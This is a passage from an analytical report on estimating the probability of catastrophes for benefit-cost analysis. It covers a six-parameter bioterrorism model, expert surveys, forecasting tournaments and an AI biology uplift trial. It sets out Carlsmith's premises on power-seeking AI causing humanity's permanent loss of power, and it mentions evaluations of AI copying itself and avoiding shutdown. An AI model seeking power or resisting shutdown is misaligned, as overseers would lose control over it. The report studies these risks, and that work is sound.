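The committee also found mathematical errors and concluded that the disease models were more detailed than the data could support. The Department had divided all its results by an undisclosed constant so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. This allowed it to rank the agents but concealed how many deaths to expect, so nobody could have used the results in a benefit-cost analysis. The committee advised against using the model for any decision until the Department had corrected it.

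### A six-parameter model of bioterrorism

A much smaller model gives an absolute risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths by releasing a virus. It multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with the education and money to attempt it
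- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection by the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then asks what would change if AI systems crossed two thresholds. The first is crossed when a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and the second when a panel of judges rates the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates for three groups, with arrows where they change. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

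| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a capable attempt each year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

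Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the total probability of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year before the thresholds and 1.1% after. His simulations, which draw each parameter from a range, give medians of 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find new dangerous viruses, the estimates would be 1.3% and 52,000 deaths a year.

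The rise to 1.0% depends on assumptions beyond the thresholds. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, the risk would go from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups in the laboratory, which raises the risk to 0.69%, and that more people would try if success were more likely, which raises it to 1.1%. No laboratory trial could measure that last effect. The second threshold changes nothing in the table, because Righetti expects the lower ability of the extra people who get that far to offset AI's help with planning.

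Most of the width of the ranges comes from two parameters: the rate at which PhDs would try, which runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year, and the number of deaths, which runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Each varies by a factor of 100, while the number of PhDs varies by a factor of ten and the chance of an epidemic by a factor of four. Laboratory experiments can't narrow either of the two widest ranges. The estimated death toll also depends on the heavy tail of past epidemics. Most of Righetti's sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

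The 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulations, but the benefit-cost formula requires averages. A few simulations with very high death tolls pull the average far above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the same medians and ranges imply averages of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. The increase due to AI would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. Righetti values the 12,000 at about $100 billion, applying an American value of a statistical life to deaths worldwide. A national analysis would count only a fraction of those deaths, and a global one might use a lower value for poorer countries, as NASA's asteroid study did.

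Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year before the thresholds and 0.6% after, with 2,000 and 8,000 deaths respectively. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the reviewers had first read Righetti's draft and reasoning. Even so, some gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

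The model covers only one kind of attack, so it leaves out the biological weapons risk from states, larger groups and diseases that don't spread from person to person. The National Research Council's objection also applies to the model, because the share of people who would try an attack is an input. Righetti roughly accounts for how attackers would respond by assuming that more people would try if success were easier.

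### Chains of premises about AI

The best-known model of this kind for AI is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises about the period to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act as agents and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
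2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend than ones that don't but are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the faulty systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This ends with humanity permanently losing power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

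Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. This chain of premises is now mainly of historical interest, because the first estimate predates ChatGPT. Setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 10%. Like Toby Ord's 10% for AI, the result is not a probability of mass death, so a benefit-cost analysis would need a further step to estimate that.

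Carlsmith broke the question into premises, but reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to those premises still disagreed widely, with overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

Critics say that long chains push the answer towards zero. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won. One unlikely success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but 50% is hard to justify for the later stages. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance at each stage, considered separately, is 50%, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But his chance of surviving all six is about 27% (half of 0.9^6), because a candidate who has survived the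 first few stages is probably strong and so has much more than a 50% chance at each later one.

In principle, Carlsmith's premises avoid this error because each is conditional on the earlier ones. But people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and they are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%. Understating each step greatly lowers the product, which is 74% for six steps at 95% but 26% for six at 80%. The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst frames the question, since a chain of six things that must go right for AI to be safe would make safety look unlikely. Analysts can check for this bias by also estimating the answer directly, or with a chain of two or three steps, and looking for the source of any large difference.

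Other researchers have tried to base their estimates for the steps on tests of what AI systems can do. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked for probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. A larger study later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this to nine kinds of attack. It estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates came from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts.

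The benchmark scores in these models are measured, but analysts still have to judge what probability a score implies. An AI system that solves a hacking puzzle might not help a criminal hack a bank. Once AI systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores are also nearly the same, even if the systems differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. These models are easier to check for cyberattacks than for pandemics, because cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to compare the predictions with real losses.

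### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a catastrophe X is

**P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)**

In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion. The report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

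A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for most research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Before an American particle collider opened in 2000, physicists calculated that it had less than a 1 in 500 million chance per year of creating a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument did contain a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for survivorship bias. Correcting this gave an even lower risk, but nobody had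 known in advance that it would.

If a moderate estimate is wrong, the true risk could be higher or lower, but allowing for error can raise the estimate by more than it can lower it. If there is a 20% chance that Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is badly wrong, the best estimate can fall by at most a fifth, to 0.12%, even if the alternative is no risk at all. If the alternative is 1% a year, the best estimate rises to 0.32%. For an estimate of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a newer collider below 10^−40, but no argument could be reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability.

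Another objection is that the argument could make anything look dangerous, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but even with a 90% chance that it is, the risk in their example would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

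The harder problem is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. An analyst can get almost any total by choosing this number, so the formula is more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for replacing it. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help more. If two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and don't share a mistake, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

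Allowing for model error raises the baseline risk, but it doesn't necessarily raise the benefit of a programme. Suppose a safety measure would halve the one-in-a-billion risk that the report describes, and an analyst adds one in a million to the baseline for possible flaws in the report. Unless the measure also protects against whatever the report missed, it still removes only half of one in a billion. Assuming that it halves the new baseline would overstate the benefit about a thousandfold.

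## Probabilities from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Analysts have no data on most steps in a model of bioterrorism or an AI takeover, so they ask people for estimates. They can also skip the model and ask for the probability of the catastrophe itself. Doing either in a structured way is called expert elicitation, and the results depend heavily on whom the analysts ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

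### Delphi rounds and calibration questions

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps senior or talkative people from dominating, as they often do on committees. The answers tend to move closer together, but it is hard to tell whether people have learned something or just dislike standing out.

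*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. That number fell to five when the experts assumed practical safeguards.

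A benefit-cost analysis could not use these figures because the thresholds for a catastrophe differed greatly in severity. An outcome counted if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. At the US health department's value of a statistical life, a million deaths are equivalent to about $14 trillion, 140 times the financial threshold. The 18 risks also overlap, since the list has separate entries for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, so an analyst cannot combine them as if they were independent. Doing so would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 above 85%.

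The usual Delphi summary weights every expert equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016) sets out the calculation. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions, for which the analyst can find out the true answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

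The method compares these expected shares (p) with the observed shares (s) over N questions, adding up the four intervals:

**D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)**

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a D at least this large by chance. Suppose that on ten test questions, expert A's intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Then D is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. Expert B's intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so only four answers fall in the two middle intervals, which should have held nine. B's D is 15 and the calibration score is 0.002.

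An expert's weight is the calibration score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with calibration scores below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. The information score varies much less than the calibration score, so B could not make up a 400-fold deficit in calibration by giving very narrow ranges. In the long run, experts get the highest expected weight by stating what they really believe.

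Cooke lists 33 applications since 2006, on subjects including volcanoes, melting ice sheets and the doses at which biological weapons infect people. In all of these fields, analysts can find calibration questions that resemble the ones they want answered, but such questions are much harder to find for the probability of a catastrophe. A virologist who gives accurate ranges for last year's case counts may still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

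### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy, usually on questions that resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend this method to questions about the period up to 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the source of the forecasts on engineered pathogens in the first section. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts). They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages.

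The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners on the long-run questions, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. This encourages people to look for the answer that a well-informed group would reach, but it does not correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population of 5,000 or less, according to *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). The table gives median forecasts. Those for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks*, as does the nuclear comparison, and those for AI from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

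| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The organisers reported that, in percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The ratio of their estimates matters more for benefit-cost analysis, because benefits are proportional to the baseline probability. By that measure, the groups disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war as about extinction from AI.

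### Why discussion did not settle the disagreement

After four months of discussion, neither group had moved much, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be strange if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less strange if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

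Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. Some described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and comment threads where replies could take more than a week. One participant had forgotten the details of the original forecast by the time a reply came.

A follow-up project in April and May 2023 removed most of these obstacles. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered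 their estimates attributed this to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The gap nearly closed when the forecasts covered a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%.

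The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. A few more years of evidence will probably not give analysts an agreed baseline for AI.

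The gap matters for how much to spend. A programme that only just covers its cost if the risk is 0.12% would return 167 times its cost if the risk is 20%, assuming it cuts the risk by the same proportion in both cases. Some sceptics thought the gap should make no difference to policy because even a 1% risk was far too high, which may be right about whether to do anything at all.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

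By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

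Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on four tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Three of the tests were sets of exam-style questions, and the fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

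Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. In both fields, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only in the field where change was fast.

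These results are little help in deciding whose long-run estimates to trust, because the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk. The test was also weak, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended current trends.

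The results on AI progress are some evidence for the experts' view of AI. The experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, though the four tests all reflect one trend and should count as little more than a single observation. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions for the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Faster progress does not have to mean more danger, but by the superforecasters' own reasoning, anyone who underestimated progress probably also underestimated the risk.

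Larger collections of forecasts show that crowds can be accurate over shorter periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that in an analysis of about a million resolved questions, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the most consequential areas. The forecast horizons ranged from hours to years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* cites Luke Muehlhauser's literature review, which found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

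### Current forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The best current source for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

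The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without either assumption, and forecasts by four leading AI models from September 2026. All the figures are medians.

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
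| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which asked about the benefits of AI in June and July. The Wave 9 figures are therefore still the latest from the panel.

The second row fits the first section's constant-rate assumption fairly well. It implies a risk of about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year until 2050, and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. For a budget covering the next ten years, the baseline risk is roughly 0.8%. With rapid progress, the risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards.

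The difference between the slow and rapid rows does not estimate what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because forecasters may have accounted for other differences between the two worlds. A world with slow progress might, for example, have had a war or a financial crisis. In their written explanations, forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

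Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 10% by 2100, or 15% if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid case and 30% in the slow case. Some found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, because AI was becoming so connected to everything else. This creates a risk of double counting, since an attack with a virus that AI helped design could be included in the estimates for both AI and pandemics.

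The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, about thirty times the figure for a catastrophe, and superforecasters gave it 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened, there was an even chance it would be by 2035, so the experts' probability by 2035 is about 31%. The Delphi experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks by 2030, mostly for events with far higher death tolls. The two panels' answers are hard to reconcile, although both panels consist of AI experts questioned within a year of each other.

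In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the spread in the panel's early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty individual experts expressed about their own answers. An analyst who consulted only one expert would miss much of the uncertainty, even if that expert was candid about their own.

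Forecasts from AI models deserve some attention now that the best models match superforecasters on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) points out that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional ones. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were trained on much of the same writing, including earlier surveys of experts, so their forecasts are not independent of the human ones or of each other.

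### Combining answers that differ

All the figures so far are medians, which is a problem for benefit-cost analysis. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe over the next decade at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is the middle value, the arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, which is the same as averaging on a logarithmic scale. The last column applies each result to the $50 billion programme from the first section, which cuts the risk by a tenth.

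| Method | Combined probability | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 9.1 |

If the analyst thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, an expected-value calculation requires the arithmetic mean. The five benefit-cost ratios would be 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 4 and 40, which average 9.1. The median would be the same if the 10% estimate were only slightly above the middle one, even though the one-in-five chance that 10% is correct accounts for most of the programme's expected benefit.

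Estimates in most surveys of rare catastrophes are skewed, with the mean above the median, so the median is usually too low for benefit-cost analysis. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5%, while the mean was 16%. The survey is now out of date as a guide to AI, but the gap between its median and mean is typical.

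The main argument against the arithmetic mean is that it gives the most extreme expert nearly all the influence. In the example, the 10% estimate supplies 88% of the total. If that expert had said 1%, the mean would have been 0.48% and the ratio 1.9, while the median would not have changed. One expert who misread the question could therefore determine whether the programme goes ahead. In the tournament's accuracy check, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is practical evidence in its favour. But questions on which the median and mean are close can't show which is better when the two differ by a factor of nearly eight.

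A more theoretical objection to taking the arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities is that the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one expert says 1% and another 50%, and then they observe something ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. They should update to 9% and 91%, which average 50%. But an analyst who averaged the original estimates first, to get 25.5%, and then updated would end up at 77%. Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives the same answer in either order.

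But the analyst should also have given more weight to the expert who said 50%, because the observation was much less surprising to that expert. With the new weights, averaging the updated forecasts also gives 77%. The geometric mean makes more sense when each expert holds a different piece of evidence and the analyst wants to combine them. Experts on catastrophes have mostly read the same literature and disagree about how to interpret it, so their forecasts are more like five rival theories, one of which might be right.

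Cooke's results also favour averaging the experts' full probability distributions arithmetically rather than harmonically, which produces narrower ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies, the harmonic average was so inaccurate on the calibration questions that a statistical test would reject it at the 5% level. Arithmetic averages were considerably more accurate, whether or not Cooke weighted the experts by performance. The questions concerned quantities, not rare events, so the results show only that methods which suppress disagreement tend to be overconfident.

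It seems best to use the arithmetic mean with openly chosen weights for each expert. If the analyst finds the 10% estimate poorly argued and gives it a weight of 5% instead of 20%, with the rest shared equally, the combined probability is 0.83% and the ratio is 3.3. Others can then dispute the 5% weight. Switching to the median also discounts the extreme estimate, but nobody has to justify discounting it.

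### Who agrees to answer

Expert samples are not random, and people who agree to spend months forecasting catastrophes may be unusually worried about them. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). In the follow-up project, the funder's staff and others in the same movement referred the worried experts. Large surveys have a similar problem, since only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied.

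Estimates seem to depend on which experts are surveyed. LEAP's experts gave a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, less than half the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022, even though AI had since advanced faster than either group in the tournament expected. The two questions were similar, so the most likely reason for the difference is that different people answered them.

Links to effective altruism don't fully explain the high estimates. The tournament's experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times the probability that Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, gave for existential catastrophe of any kind from nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This pattern seems to reflect a general attitude to risk more than the doctrine of one movement, but people with that attitude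 may still be over-represented among those who choose to study catastrophes.

An analyst can't remove this bias by recruiting only people with no interest in the subject, because they would know less about it. Reporting the results by group at least shows how much the bias could matter. The experts' estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is six times the superforecasters', so a programme that returns ten times its cost on the experts' figure still passes a benefit-cost test on the superforecasters' figure, but one that returns three times its cost does not.

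### How the wording changes the answer

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds. The two versions also gave different examples, and those in the odds version included some very unlikely events, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the odds themselves.

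A member of the institute's staff replied that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Critics answered that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only a hundred, the 3% for extinction from AI would become 0.03%. Experts may also have anchored on earlier estimates, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven, four of them exactly 5%.

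Respondents can also answer a different question from the one the survey's readers have in mind. LEAP asked its panel what share of panellists would later say AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios, but someone who is certain progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

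### Errors at very low probabilities

People have plenty of practice judging chances between 5% and 95%, but almost none distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The usual rewards for accuracy give forecasters little reason to improve at this. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Under this rule, someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% does only 0.00008 points worse on average than someone who says 0.1%.

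Track records are not much better at exposing such errors. If a forecaster assigns a 0.1% probability to events that happen 1% of the time, it takes about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event. The tournament's accuracy check had 38 questions in total.

Mistakes in estimating very low probabilities also tend to push averages upwards, because a very low estimate has far more room to rise than to fall. Suppose 98 out of 100 people sincerely answer 0.01%, and the other two carelessly answer 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, a hundred times what nearly everyone believes, while the median is 0.01%. This is the best practical reason to distrust a mean from a large public survey. It applies less to a small panel whose members explain their answers, because the analyst can ask whether someone really meant 50%.

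Forecasters who have done well by expecting nothing dramatic to happen may make the opposite error and round an unfamiliar risk down to almost nothing. The tournament's superforecasters rated extinction from nuclear war as seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the experts rated the pathogen as nearly twice as likely as nuclear war. The two rankings can't both be right, and no record of short-range forecasts shows which group was wrong.

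People might give more consistent answers if asked to compare a catastrophe with small risks of known size, such as the lifetime chance of about 1 in 300,000 of being killed by lightning. Forecasting Research Institute staff said in 2023 that researchers had hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities, and that the institute was working on it. Until such methods have a track record, an elicited figure of 0.01% is best read as meaning that the risk is very small. Such figures are not precise enough to support a benefit-cost analysis whose conclusion would reverse if the figure were 0.1%.

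## Controlled trials as a check on expert judgement

Researchers can sometimes run a randomised experiment on a single step in the sequence leading to a catastrophe, though not on the catastrophe itself. For bioterrorism, one such step is the laboratory work. An uplift trial gives some participants access to an AI system and measures whether they do better at a task than participants without it. The result can replace one of the guesses in a causal model. If experts predict the result beforehand, the trial also tests their judgement on a question much more closely related to the catastrophe than the price of hydrogen is.

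### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the process of building a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

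Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. The scientists who judged their work did not know which group it came from. The team had registered its main measure in advance, so it could not choose a more favorable one later.

That measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 participants with the internet alone did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is not statistically significant: chance could easily have produced it.

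This result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the lower rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

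The AI group did slightly better in the more detailed results. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members completed the step. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, which weakens it, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison based on nine successes. A modest benefit seems the most likely explanation.

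For a risk estimate, the absolute difference in success rates matters more than the ratio, because it determines how many more people could do the work. A rough calculation from the trial's two success rates gives a 95% interval for this difference from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The trial therefore makes an improvement of 15 points very unlikely, though it can't rule out a doubling of a low success rate.

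### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
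| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the error about the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about 1 in 280. The forecast for the internet-only group is easier to defend, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

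The two overall medians imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is still within the trial's range. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they might have been right about the ratio.

The virologists did worst, even though they know most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

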